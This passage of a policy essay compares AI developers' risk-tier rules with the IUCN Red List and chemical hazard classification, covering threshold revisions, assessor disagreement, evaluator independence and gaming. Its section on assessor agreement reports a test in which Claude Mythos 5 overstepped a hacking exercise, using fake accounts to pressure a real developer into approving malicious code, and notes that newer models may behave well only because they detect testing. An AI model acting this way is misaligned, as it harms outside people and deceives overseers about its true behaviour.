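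Until then, an updated model should keep the tier of the model it came from. The same default is reasonable for a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one. The smaller model will often be less capable, but the developer can show that with tests.

### Fast up, slow down, and a reason every time

The Red List's transfer rules suggest that a developer should raise a model's tier as soon as the evidence calls for it, lower it slowly, and publish a coded reason for each change. The codes and conditions would need to be somewhat different for AI:

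| Reason for moving down | Example | What the developer should have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Model changed | Retraining removes knowledge of pathogens | Evaluate the new version fully, including attempts to restore the knowledge |
| New information | A larger trial finds a smaller effect | Repeat the full evaluation and wait |
| Error | A high score came from a faulty test | Repeat the full evaluation |
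| World changed | Software makers fix the flaws a model could exploit | Wait, and lower the tier only if it measures risk |
| Threshold changed | The developer rewrites the definition | Publish the result under both definitions |
| More tolerance of doubt | The developer now accepts weaker evidence | Keep the tier |

The last row is stricter than the Red List, which allows a change in attitude to risk if the assessor records it. Red List assessors rarely profit from the result, but an AI developer would have an obvious reason to become less cautious if doing so could lower its model's tier.

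The length of the wait is harder to copy. Anthropic followed Claude Opus 4 with Opus 4.1 after less than three months and Opus 4.5 after about six. Five years is far longer than a model usually remains a company's leading model, and even six months can be most of that time. A developer could reasonably object that such a rule would make every classification permanent.

A developer gains little by lowering the tier of a model it is about to replace, and much more if the replacement starts in a lower tier. The rule that slows moves to a lower tier should therefore apply to the whole line of models. A successor would start in its predecessor's tier unless a cheap screening test showed that it was far less capable. It would then move to a lower tier only after passing two full evaluations, perhaps three months apart, with outside testers running the second.

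If two evaluations each had a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability, and their mistakes were unrelated, the chance that both would miss it would be 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. The real chance would be higher, because teams using similar methods tend to miss the same things. The second team should therefore choose its own methods, and the evaluations should be far enough apart for new methods to appear.

Three months is still a large part of a model's commercial life. In a tier like Level 3, the developer could sell the model during that time with the stronger safeguards it had already built for the predecessor. The developer would lose far more revenue in a tier that prevents release altogether, so a regulator might reasonably allow a shorter wait there if outside testers had full access to the model from the start. The wait should be longer if the developer plans to publish the model's weights,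 because it can't withdraw them if the lower tier turns out to be a mistake.

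## How are the category rules themselves changed?

A developer can move a model to a lower tier by rewriting the threshold, without retraining the model or learning anything new about it. IUCN has revised the Red List's thresholds once since it adopted them in 1994. Anthropic revised its thresholds six times between September 2023, when it published its first policy, and July 2026.

### Criteria and guidelines

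IUCN keeps its rules in two documents, the criteria and the guidelines. The criteria contain the categories, thresholds and main definitions, and haven't changed since 2001. IUCN wants them to stay as they are so that people can compare a species' category over time. The guidelines explain how to apply the criteria. Akçakaya and colleagues count 16 updates to the guidelines, and IUCN expects these updates mostly to add detail.

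Some of the changes to the guidelines were quite important:

| Year | Change to the guidelines |
|---|---|
| 2003, 2017 | Assessors measure area of occupancy on a 2 km grid |
| 2006 | Extent of occurrence is the smallest convex shape around all the sites |
| 2008 | Assessors can flag a Critically Endangered species as "Possibly Extinct" |
| 2011 | For populations that fluctuate a lot, assessors can fit a trend to a longer run of counts |
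| 2019 | New methods for inferring that a species is extinct |
| 2022 | Depending on conservation no longer qualifies a species as Near Threatened |

The guidelines can also affect which category a species is placed in. They contain the grid rule, and a different grid could move a species by a whole category. The 2022 change presumably moved some species from Near Threatened to Least Concern without any change in the criteria. IUCN is working on a quicker procedure for small changes to the criteria, which could be used to add the grid rule to them.

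Changing a threshold is more disruptive. In 2001 IUCN raised the population decline needed for Vulnerable under criterion A from 20% to 30%. Suppose two of the ten bird species in a group have declined by 25% and the other eight are Least Concern. Under the 20% threshold the two are Vulnerable, and the Red List Index is 1 − 4 ÷ 50 = 0.92. If both became Near Threatened under the 30% threshold, the index would be 1 − 2 ÷ 50 = 0.96, and the birds would seem to be recovering unless somebody recalculated the earlier figure. More than 100 countries publish their own red lists, and the many that base them on IUCN's criteria would have the same problem.

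### Six conditions for a major change

Akçakaya and colleagues set out six conditions for adding a criterion, moving a threshold or substantially changing a definition:

1. There is a causal reason, as well as statistical evidence, to connect the new measure with extinction in the next 10 to 100 years.
2. The evidence doesn't rely on species' current Red List categories.
3. The proposal takes account of both missed species and false alarms.
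4. Tests show that the change reduces uncertainty or moves some species to a higher category.
5. The measure works for most kinds of species, apart from micro-organisms, and is practical to use.
6. The overall level of risk in each category stays about the same.

The second condition prevents a circular argument. Suppose researchers propose a measure of genetic diversity and find that it closely matches the current categories. Assessors would then learn little from it. If it didn't match, either the measure or the categories could be wrong, and only a comparison with real or simulated extinctions could show which.

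The third condition matters because a measure can catch every endangered species by listing far too many. Suppose 100 species in a group of 1,000 are in real danger:

| | In danger and listed | Safe but listed | Share of listed species in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current criteria | 85 | 45 | 65% |
| Proposed criteria | 100 | 300 | 25% |

The proposal would catch 15 more species but also raise 255 more false alarms. That trade-off may be worthwhile, but the proposal's supporters have to justify it.

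The fourth condition follows from the rule that a species takes the highest category it qualifies for. Under that rule, an added criterion can never lower a species' category, so it has no effect unless it raises some species' category or reduces uncertainty.

### Do the conditions keep out better measures?

Akçakaya and colleagues know of no proposed major change that meets all six conditions. This may be because the proposals are weak or because the conditions are too hard to meet.

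Critics have some grounds for the second reading. Researchers have published many proposals for improving the Red List, and assessors have adopted very few. Edgar argued in 2025 that the criteria fail to recognise most threatened and extinct species. If he is right, a proper correction would reclassify a great many species, and the sixth condition requires special scrutiny for any change that does so. The fifth condition makes it hard to add a measure that works very well for corals but not for mammals. The first requires statistics about extinction, which is usually slow and hard to observe.

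But IUCN can fix some faults by updating its guidance, without changing the criteria. The 2025 preprint *Red List criteria underestimate climate-related extinction risk of range-shifting species* found a problem with the assumption that a population shrinks in proportion to its habitat. That assumption is in the guidance on climate change, which IUCN last updated in 2024.

IUCN can also create a separate measure instead of changing the Red List's rules. When some people objected that a species could be Least Concern after disappearing from much of its former range, IUCN created the Green Status of Species and left the definition of Least Concern unchanged. The Green Status measures how far a species is from full recovery and how much conservation has helped it. A species can now be Least Concern on the Red List and have a Green Status of "depleted".

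Genetic diversity is a harder case. Akçakaya and colleagues argue that the criteria already capture much of its effect, because low diversity is associated with extinction risk mainly in small populations, which criterion D covers. That is a decent reason not to add a genetic criterion now, although the existing criteria would miss a large population whose genetic problems appear only after a century.

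IUCN's caution seems justified overall. A slightly better threshold would be of little use if nobody could tell whether a change in the list reflected a change in a species' status or a change in the rules.

### A new chemical edition every two years

The United Nations revises the GHS every two years, but each country decides when to adopt a new edition and how much of it to use, so different places follow different editions.

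In October 2025, the Washington State Department of Labor and Industries' *Chapter 296-901 WAC, Globally harmonized system for hazard communication* (2025) proposed moving the state's workplace rules from mainly Revision 3 of the UN system, which dates from 2009, to mainly Revision 7, from 2017. The UN published Revision 11 in 2025. The state was following OSHA, whose update had taken effect in July 2024, and must keep its rules at least as effective as the federal ones. It used an expedited procedure without public hearings because it was only copying federal law.

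The mismatch is a nuisance for exporters, who may need different labels for different markets, but it would be much worse if the UN kept moving the main thresholds. The limits for acute oral toxicity have stayed the same since 2003, so a chemical with an oral LD50 of 120 mg/kg falls in Category 3 under any revision. Most changes add hazard classes, refine existing ones or clarify the tests.

The EU sometimes goes further than the UN. In 2023 it added hazard classes to CLP for chemicals that disrupt hormones (endocrine disruptors), in people or in the environment. It also added classes for chemicals that persist in the environment and either build up in living things or travel easily through water. Suppliers got these deadlines:

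| | New products | Products already on sale |
|---|---|---|
| Substances | 1 May 2025 | 1 November 2026 |
| Mixtures | 1 May 2026 | 1 May 2028 |

Mixtures come later because their makers first need to know how the ingredients are classified. In 2025, as part of a drive to simplify chemical law, the EU postponed some other CLP changes to January 2028, including new rules on label print size. That delay didn't affect the deadlines for the new hazard classes.

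The right-hand column is the useful part for AI. When the EU adds a hazard class, suppliers eventually have to reassess products they already sell, so old and new products end up under the same rules.

### Anthropic's revisions

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists eight updates since the original policy. Six of them changed thresholds:

| Date | Main change to thresholds | Anthropic's reason |
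|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model's ability to replicate and adapt by itself leads to more testing, but no longer triggers Level 3. A threshold for AI research is new. | The first ability didn't warrant Level 3 at the degree originally considered. Faster research could outpace safety testing. |
| March 2025 | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes is new. The research threshold becomes two: automating entry-level work, and dramatically accelerating progress. | To clarify which abilities need more than Level 3 |
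| February 2026 | A full rewrite, with a research threshold of two years' progress in one | One company can't control the risk from a whole industry |
| April 2026 | "Double" refers to the speed of AI progress, not to researchers' productivity | Readers found the wording unclear |
| May 2026 | The novel-weapons threshold is about replacing scarce experts | To "better track the threat model of concern" |
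| July 2026 | Fast but steady progress doesn't count as acceleration | The threshold is meant to detect runaway self-improvement |

The first policy also showed why tests belong in a separate document. It described some tests itself, including placeholder tasks for measuring a model's autonomy. Anthropic later replaced those tasks with ones it considered better, but didn't update the policy. Its review of the first year listed this as a case where it fell short of the policy's full requirements. Under IUCN's arrangement, Anthropic could have improved the test in the guidance without changing the threshold.

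The February 2026 rewrite drew the sharpest criticism. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The new version replaced that commitment with plans for the company and recommendations for the industry. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so nobody should have thought the commitment was permanent. But a promise that a company can withdraw when it becomes hard to keep gives little assurance, and the rewrite will make people trust the next one less.

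### OpenAI's revisions

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It tracked four areas: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. Each had four risk levels, from low to critical. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower once safeguards were in place.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dropped persuasion, narrowed autonomy to self-improvement, and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of areas for further research. OpenAI wanted to concentrate on severe risks that it could measure, and planned to handle persuasion through its usage rules. A year later, it brought manipulation back in its document for regulators, though still without tiers.

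The same revision made one clear improvement by no longer letting safeguards lower a model's score, as they could in the first version. The second version bases the tier on what the model can do, followed by a check of whether the safeguards are good enough, so a developer can't use a filter to move a model out of the tier that requires it.

### Changes shortly before a close call

Several revisions came shortly before a model that they could affect:

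| Revision | What happened around that time | Result under the old rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI drops persuasion, April 15, 2025 | OpenAI releases o3 the next day | No published persuasion rating for o3 |
| Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats that Level 3 security must stop, May 14, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 becomes the first Level 3 model eight days later | Not applicable, since this changed the safeguards and not the tier |
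| Anthropic drops the entry-level research threshold, February 24, 2026 | Two weeks earlier, it had said that ruling this threshold out was getting harder | Opus 4.6 was below it; no published result for later models |
| Anthropic rewrites the novel-weapons threshold, May 26, 2026 | In June, it finds Claude Mythos 5 harder to place than earlier models | Not published |
| Anthropic clarifies the research threshold, July 8, 2026 | Its next risk report covers models as of July 15 | Not published |

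Revising a threshold shortly before a release is weak evidence of a bad motive, even though it looks bad. If a company releases a model every two months, a revision on a random date has about a 23% chance of falling in the two weeks before a release (14 ÷ 61). Developers also have an innocent reason to revise a threshold when a model gets near it, because that is when they discover problems with its wording. In March 2025, Anthropic promised to reconsider its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards.

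The July revision is the most interesting case because the result was so close. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the research threshold by July 15 (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's private figures to calculate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards "not crossed". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that Anthropic's public report gave the factor as below 2, while the private version described a higher overall figure as plausible.

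With a margin of 1.5%, a small change in the definition could change the result. Nobody has shown that the April wording would have given a different answer, and outsiders can't easily check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

If Anthropic meant the July revision to keep it from meeting the threshold, the revision didn't work for long. On November 10, the company told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The July wording allows it to count both observed and expected progress. The revised policy was still in force on December 2.

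OpenAI handled a similar situation well in 2026, when it judged Astra under its existing thresholds even though it had already announced it would revise them.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi expects any frontier developer to change a threshold, or find a way around it, if a model crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects developers to act if a model is plainly dangerous but technically below the threshold. He thinks the two companies he discusses have mostly made good decisions so far. If so, they have used their own judgement to decide much of what the thresholds were supposed to decide.

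### Publish both results

AI developers should keep their thresholds stable, put testing details in guidance they can update freely, and publish results under both the old and new rules whenever a threshold changes.

Suppose a developer puts a model in the higher tier if it gives novices a gain of at least ten percentage points in making a known weapon. The developer then changes the rule to cover making and deploying the weapon:

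| | Gain in making it | Gain in making and deploying it | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, before the change | 12 points | 7 points | Higher tier | Lower tier |
| Model B, after the change | 14 points | 9 points | Higher tier | Lower tier |

If the developer published only the result under the rule in force at the time, Model A would be in the higher tier and Model B in the lower one. Model B would look safer, although it gives more help on both measures. If the developer published results under both the old and new rules, readers could see that Model B's lower tier was due to the rule change.

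Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI routinely re-scores older models when its rules change. Anthropic's changelog has no record of re-scoring an older model after any of the eight updates. Re-scoring is easier for AI than for species in one respect, because a developer that has kept an old model's weights can run a new test on exactly the same model, while nobody can recount the parrots that were alive in 1994. Repeating large trials for every old model would be expensive, so the developer could re-score only the last one that had a full evaluation.

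When the old and new rules disagree about a model that is already in testing, the stricter result should decide its safeguards. The new rule alone could apply from the next model onwards. This would sometimes force a developer to pay for safeguards that it now considers pointless. But a threshold can't reassure anyone if developers can set it aside whenever it is inconvenient, and thezvi argues that developers should honour thresholds even when they think a particular case shouldn't count.

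Developers can reply that the science is too young for stable thresholds, and this argument has considerable merit. If Anthropic had frozen its 2023 policy, a model would still reach Level 3 with a degree of self-replication ability that the company later decided didn't warrant that level. Even thezvi accepts that developers must sometimes loosen their rules, because they would never dare to write strict ones if they couldn't. IUCN also needed time to refine its Red List criteria, which it revised seven years after adopting them, and frontier safety frameworks are only about three years old.

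AI developers also couldn't meet IUCN's six conditions. The first requires a statistical link between the measure and the outcome, and there are no AI-caused pandemics to compare with test scores. It would be unreasonable to keep thresholds fixed until such evidence exists.

But this is only an argument against freezing thresholds. A developer that publishes two results can still revise its rules as often as it likes. It can also add a threshold without deleting the old one, as IUCN did when it created the Green Status. In February 2026 Anthropic could have kept its threshold for automating entry-level research as an early warning, alongside the one for dramatic acceleration. Its current policy says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure.

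## Do different assessors reach the same category?

Different assessors can apply the same rule and reach different categories. Given identical information about a species, some conservation experts have rated it low risk and others high risk. Chemical suppliers often classify the same substance differently. In AI, outside evaluators have agreed with Anthropic's risk ratings but rejected much of its argument for them.

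### Eighteen experts, thirteen species

In *The Consistency of Extinction Risk Classification Protocols* (2005), Regan, Burgman and colleagues gave 18 assessors the same information about 13 species. The assessors estimated the figures they needed and applied three systems, from IUCN, the conservation organisation NatureServe and Florida's wildlife agency. Under all three systems, the assessors' ratings for several species ranged from low to high risk.

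Everyone had the same file, so the differences came from how they interpreted it. Suppose a file records that a frog was "common" in the 1980s and that a recent survey found 40 at one site. One assessor might infer a decline of 35% and another 80%. Even if both applied criterion A correctly, the first would classify the frog as Vulnerable and the second as Critically Endangered.

The assessors agreed more about species at the top and bottom of the scale than about those in between, probably partly because a middle category has a boundary on each side. If estimates of a decline can be up to 15 percentage points too high or too low, every assessor will put a species with a true decline of 5% below the 30% threshold for Vulnerable. For a species with a true decline of 48%, estimates will range from 33% to 63%, and assessors will split between Vulnerable and Endangered.

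These results don't give the Red List's current error rate, because Regan and colleagues tested how individuals handle uncertain data, whereas a Red List assessment also goes through review. They recommended peer review, consensus among several assessors, training manuals and formal methods for dealing with uncertainty.

Assessors can also agree with each other and all be wrong. Keith, McCarthy and colleagues (2004), in *Protocol for listing threatened species can forecast extinction*, tested accuracy with 18 pairs of extinct and surviving birds and mammals. Some of the eight assessors did much better than others. The results improved when the researchers included the uncertainty in the estimates and combined the assessors' judgments into a consensus. The rankings then matched the outcome in 70–80% of pairs and contradicted it in 10–20%. These percentages are rough because there were only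 about 13 or 14 matches among the 18 pairs, but guessing would have produced about as many contradictions as matches.

Consensus helps because people make different mistakes. If three assessors are each right 75% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right about 84% of the time:

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 ≈ 0.84

The gain is smaller if they all trained in the same place or rely on the same misleading survey.

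In a much larger experiment, reported in *Consistency of impact assessment protocols for non-native species*, González-Moreno, Lazzaro and colleagues had 89 specialists assess the harm done by 57 species using 11 scoring systems. This produced 2,614 assessments. They measured disagreement by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the scores divided by their average. It averaged 40% and had a maximum of 223%. Five assessors who gave one species scores of 5, 8, 10, 11 and 16 would disagree by about the average amount.

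Specialists agreed with each other more if they knew the species better or used a system with fewer score levels. The effect of fewer levels is partly automatic, since a scale with only one level would produce perfect agreement. AI developers could make their tiers look more reliable by making them broader, but the tiers would be less useful for choosing safeguards.

The choice of system matters as well as the choice of assessor. O'Grady, Burgman and colleagues (2004) ranked 55 species and other groups, mostly vertebrates, under the same three systems that Regan and colleagues used. The rankings correlated with each other at 0.58 to 0.69, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They correlated less closely with extinction probabilities calculated from models, at 0.28 to 0.37. The models can be wrong too, so these low correlations could be due to errors in the models, the classification systems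 or both.

### Is a fenced animal wild?

Some disagreements come from ambiguous guidelines rather than from the data. *Ambiguity in guideline definitions introduces assessor bias and influences consistency* (Hayward et al., 2015) looked at animals in fenced reserves. Red List assessors count only wild animals. Under IUCN's 2014 guidelines, a population wasn't wild if it would die out within ten years without intensive management, such as "regularly" adding animals from captivity. It could still be wild if managers added them "occasionally", but IUCN didn't specify how often counted as "regularly".

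Assessors in different countries therefore counted differently. Some Australian assessors left out mammals in reserves fenced to keep out introduced predators, while New Zealand's national assessors counted animals in similar reserves. South African assessors also counted fenced animals. Leaving them out would have reduced the global count of cheetahs by 8%, African wild dogs by 5% and lions by 4%.

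The effect could be much larger for a rarer species. Suppose a small marsupial has 200 mature individuals outside fences and 400 inside. An assessor who counts all 600 would list it as Vulnerable under criterion D, and one who leaves out the fenced animals would list it as Endangered. They could agree on both counts and still choose different categories, so they need a better definition of "wild" rather than another survey.

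Hayward and colleagues recommend numerical limits for terms like these, published case studies of difficult assessments, and a compulsory online course. They also worry about deliberate bias, especially when a category affects trade or a project's funding. They want every assessment of a species that people trade or use to represent dissenting views, including those of people who favour use and people who favour strict protection.

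An AI threshold based on "significant" help has the same weakness as the definition of "wild".

### One substance, several labels

Companies that sell chemicals in the EU report their classifications to a public inventory run by ECHA. ECHA (2013) reported in slides that about 25% of substances had conflicting entries. The share must have been higher among substances with several suppliers, since a substance with one supplier normally has only one entry. DGUV's *Classification and Labelling Inventory (C&L)*, a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, now describes "numerous different classifications for most substances". It gives no count, so the two sources can't show how fast disagreement has grown.

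Some of these conflicts are legitimate. One company's version of a substance may contain a dangerous impurity that another's lacks, or one company may sell it as a fine powder and another as solid blocks. Other conflicts arise because companies have different data or interpret the same data differently. ECHA also found that mistakes were common, such as a missing label element or the wrong hazard statement. However, DGUV warns that people usually can't tell from the inventory why two entries differ.

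Mistakes are common on finished products too. ECHA's *44% of hazardous mixtures not compliant with classification and labelling obligations* reports on checks of several duties, including those on labels and safety data sheets. The 44% suggests that many conflicting entries come from carelessness, but because it covers all these duties, it is not a rate of disagreement about hazards.

The inventory groups identical entries and shows how many companies submitted each one, according to the Irish Health and Safety Authority's *C&L Inventory*. This is a good way to publish disagreement, but the counts can mislead. If 200 companies copied one supplier's data sheet and three others tested the substance themselves and reached a different classification, the copied classification would look better supported.

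CLP requires suppliers of the same substance to "make every effort" to agree on an entry. The 2024 revision, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2865*, also requires a supplier to give a reason if its classification is milder than the most severe one in the inventory for that type of hazard. This should make it easier to tell whether a milder classification reflects a purer product or a careless entry. A harmonised classification removes the conflict, but most substances don't have one.

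### Why two agencies disagreed about glyphosate

In March 2015, IARC put the weedkiller glyphosate in Group 2A, "probably carcinogenic". In November, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to people and didn't need a cancer classification under CLP.

IARC assesses hazard, while EFSA also assesses risk, for example by setting a safe daily intake. People often cite this difference to explain how both could be right, but it only partly explains the disagreement, because EFSA's conclusion about cancer also concerned hazard. ECHA's Committee for Risk Assessment, which despite its name considers only hazard when it classifies a chemical, also decided against a cancer classification in 2017 and again in 2022.

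The two agencies asked somewhat different questions. EFSA assessed glyphosate itself, while IARC also considered studies of commercial weedkillers, which contain other ingredients. If a product damages DNA and pure glyphosate doesn't, a warning might be justified for the product but not for the ingredient. More studies of pure glyphosate wouldn't settle which one the agencies should assess.

IARC and EFSA also used different evidence. IARC relies on publicly available studies, whereas EFSA could use unpublished ones from manufacturers as well. This gave EFSA more evidence, but outsiders had more trouble checking its sources.

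They even drew different conclusions from the same animals. In one study, researchers gave male mice no glyphosate or one of three doses, with 50 mice in each group. The number that developed a cancer of the blood vessels was:

| Dose (mg/kg a day) | 0 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mice with the cancer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

One analysis compares the top dose with no dose. If glyphosate had no effect, the chance that all four cancers among those 100 mice would be in the treated group is about 5.9%, just above the usual 5% cut-off. Another analysis looks for a trend across all four groups. The chance that all four cancers among the 200 mice would be in the top group is about 0.4%, which is strong evidence of an effect.

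IARC gave more weight to the trend. The European reviewers gave more weight to the comparison between groups, and to the fact that untreated mice in other studies sometimes had similar numbers of these cancers. The agencies could disagree without either making a counting error. A larger study and choosing the statistical test before seeing the results could both help with this part of the dispute.

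In 2016, a joint panel of WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer risk to people through their diet. The panel assessed the risk from the small amounts left in food. WHO's own cancer agency had addressed a different question, so the two conclusions did not conflict, though they seemed to.

### The same rating for different reasons

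Anthropic's August 2026 risk report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives the view of three researchers at METR. Their best guess was that the rating was right, but mainly because Anthropic's models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

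Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A table of ratings would show only that Anthropic and METR agree, but their different reasons lead to different predictions. If the risk is low because Anthropic's models are well aligned and closely monitored, it may stay low when the next model is more capable, but if it is low because the models can't do much damage, it will rise as they improve.

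The same thing had happened with an earlier report. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. But METR was persuaded by later evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed on the evidence in Anthropic's February report alone. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

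The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. The test led to a disagreement about causes.

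Anthropic and AISI then published separate investigations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. One explanation was better training, and the other was that the newer models had noticed they were being tested, which would make their good behaviour weak evidence of what they do elsewhere.

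### How independent are the evaluators?

Outside evaluators have often depended heavily on the developer. METR (2026) had ten business days, unpaid, to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic released it. METR ran a few tests itself but relied mainly on other evidence, much of it from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the misalignment review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions.

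Access has improved since then. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, and that the company cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic can still redact confidential facts.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that even this is not enough, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw the access at any time. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to decline an audit.

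These ties haven't stopped METR from publishing serious criticism of Anthropic, but so far it has agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. Nobody knows whether the arrangement would still work if METR concluded that Anthropic had to withdraw its most profitable model.

### Separate answers first

These cases suggest that several independent assessors should get the same file on a model, each choose a tier, and publish any disagreement. Three assessors would be a reasonable start. They should write down their choices before they talk, because otherwise the most confident person may persuade the others too early. They could then discuss the case and publish both their first and final choices.

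They should also record why they disagreed, because different causes need different remedies:

| Cause of disagreement | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Different evidence | Only one agency has the manufacturers' studies | Share the studies |
| Different readings of the same evidence | Four cancers look like a trend or like chance | Run a larger study, and choose the statistical test in advance |
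| A vague rule | "Regularly" adding captive animals | Set a number |
| Different questions | The pure chemical or the product | Answer both |
| Different attitudes to risk | One assessor wants stronger proof of danger | Set one risk tolerance for everyone |

Someone still has to combine the three assessors' answers into one tier. If the highest answer always set the tier, and each assessor had an independent 10% chance of wrongly choosing the higher tier, the panel would raise a false alarm about 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). Requiring two votes for the higher tier would reduce this to about 3%, but the panel could then overrule the one biologist who had noticed a real danger. The number of votes required is effectively a risk tolerance, so it should be the same for every model.

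Giving all three assessors the same file shows how much their judgments differ, but if the developer has left something out, all three will miss it. At least one assessor should therefore be able to question staff, ask for internal records and run new tests.

The assessors also have to form their own judgments. Germany's risk assessment institute, which drafted the European review of glyphosate, copied long passages from the manufacturers' application. It defended this as normal practice, but copied passages are not an independent assessment. Anthropic's August risk report included a review by Claude. That review may catch errors, but it is hardly independent evidence on whether Claude is misaligned.

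Developers have good reasons to limit what assessors see and publish. People could misuse a version of a model without refusals, or a detailed account of how it helped someone grow a pathogen. Developers also have commercial secrets to protect. Anthropic said it redacted evidence from METR's assessment of its research speed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

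Assessors can publish their tiers and explain why they disagree without publishing the evidence. They can also say, as METR does, whether their conclusions depended on anything the developer removed. Readers would then know how much they still have to take on the assessors' word.

The need for experts is probably the hardest burden to reduce. Few people know both how to grow a virus and how to test an AI model, and many of them have worked with the developers. Three separate assessments of every release would take up much of their time, and might delay both the release of harmless models and the assessment of more dangerous ones.

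A panel is most useful for close calls, since experts disagree most about the middle of a scale. One outside assessor could handle the clear cases and call in two others whenever more than one tier was plausible. The assessor would have to make that decision, because a developer would have a reason to describe a close call as a clear one.

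## How are categories gamed, and what prevents it?

Gaming a classification means changing a thing's category without changing the danger it poses. A model deserves a lower tier if its developer retrains it until it has really lost its knowledge of pathogens, but a developer that gets the same tier by running an easier test has gamed the system. The definition leaves out intent because outsiders can usually see that a category changed but not why.

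| Form of gaming | Imaginary example |
|---|---|
| Moving the measured quantity just past a threshold | A company cuts its output of a chemical from 105 tonnes a year to 95 |
| Choosing the test | A developer runs five tests of the same skill and publishes the lowest score |
| Withholding data | A company leaves an unwelcome study out of its file |
| Redefining or replacing the item | A manufacturer swaps a restricted chemical for a close relative with the same effects |
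| Pressing the classifier | A politician tells government biologists not to protect a species |

### Staying under a tonnage band

REACH requires more safety studies at higher tonnages, so a company can save money by staying in a lower band. European Commission's *Monitoring the Impacts of REACH on Innovation, Competitiveness and SMEs* (2015) gives the testing costs that officials had forecast for each substance:

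| Tonnes a year | Forecast cost of testing |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | €8,023 |
| 10–100 | €59,699 |
| 100–1,000 | €135,036 |
| Over 1,000 | €120,793 |

On these figures, a company that cut its volume from 105 tonnes to 95 would save about €75,000 in testing. People would be exposed to slightly less of the chemical, but it would be just as hazardous and regulators would know less about it.

When the Commission's researchers asked 123 companies how they had responded to the cost of registration, nearly half said they had simply paid it. But 9% (about 11 companies) said they had altered production to get into a lower band or avoid registering. Another 5% had stopped covering their customers' uses and registered the substance only as an intermediate, a chemical used up in making another one.

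These companies admitted their motive by choosing an answer that mentioned saving money, but the survey doesn't show how far they cut their volumes. A company that went from 105 tonnes to 95 barely reduced exposure compared with one that went from 900 to 90. The researchers also had to assume that companies had made less of the chemical rather than split into smaller businesses that each stayed under the threshold.

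In a dispute over 1,6-dichlorohexane, the volumes and dates are on record, but BASF's motive for lowering its registered tonnage isn't. BASF had registered the chemical in the 100–1,000 tonne band. In January 2022, ECHA sent the company a draft decision after checking its file, and four months later BASF moved its registration down to 10–100 tonnes. BASF explained that one customer had always bought more than 100 tonnes a year and had just announced that it would need less. ECHA disregarded the change because BASF had still been in the higher band in 2021.

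BASF appealed and won. The ECHA Board of Appeal's *Decision of the Board of Appeal of the European Chemicals Agency* (2024) faults ECHA for looking at a single year's volume and never examining BASF's explanation. ECHA had to prove an abuse and had not yet gathered any evidence of one. The board sent the case back to ECHA, so whether BASF gamed the band remains unresolved.

ECHA's earlier defence was to ignore any change of tonnage after a draft decision. It announced this policy in 2019, as Steptoe's *European Chemicals Agency to consider tonnage downgrades after the draft decision* recounts, but the board ruled against it in 2021. ECHA then began accepting late changes from companies that could prove their volume for the preceding year, according to its *Tonnage band changes may now be taken into account* (2022). This test failed in the BASF case. In guidance reproduced in Xixisys' *Will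 ECHA take into account the dossier update*, ECHA also asks for the current year's volume and tells companies not to change bands because of a temporary dip.

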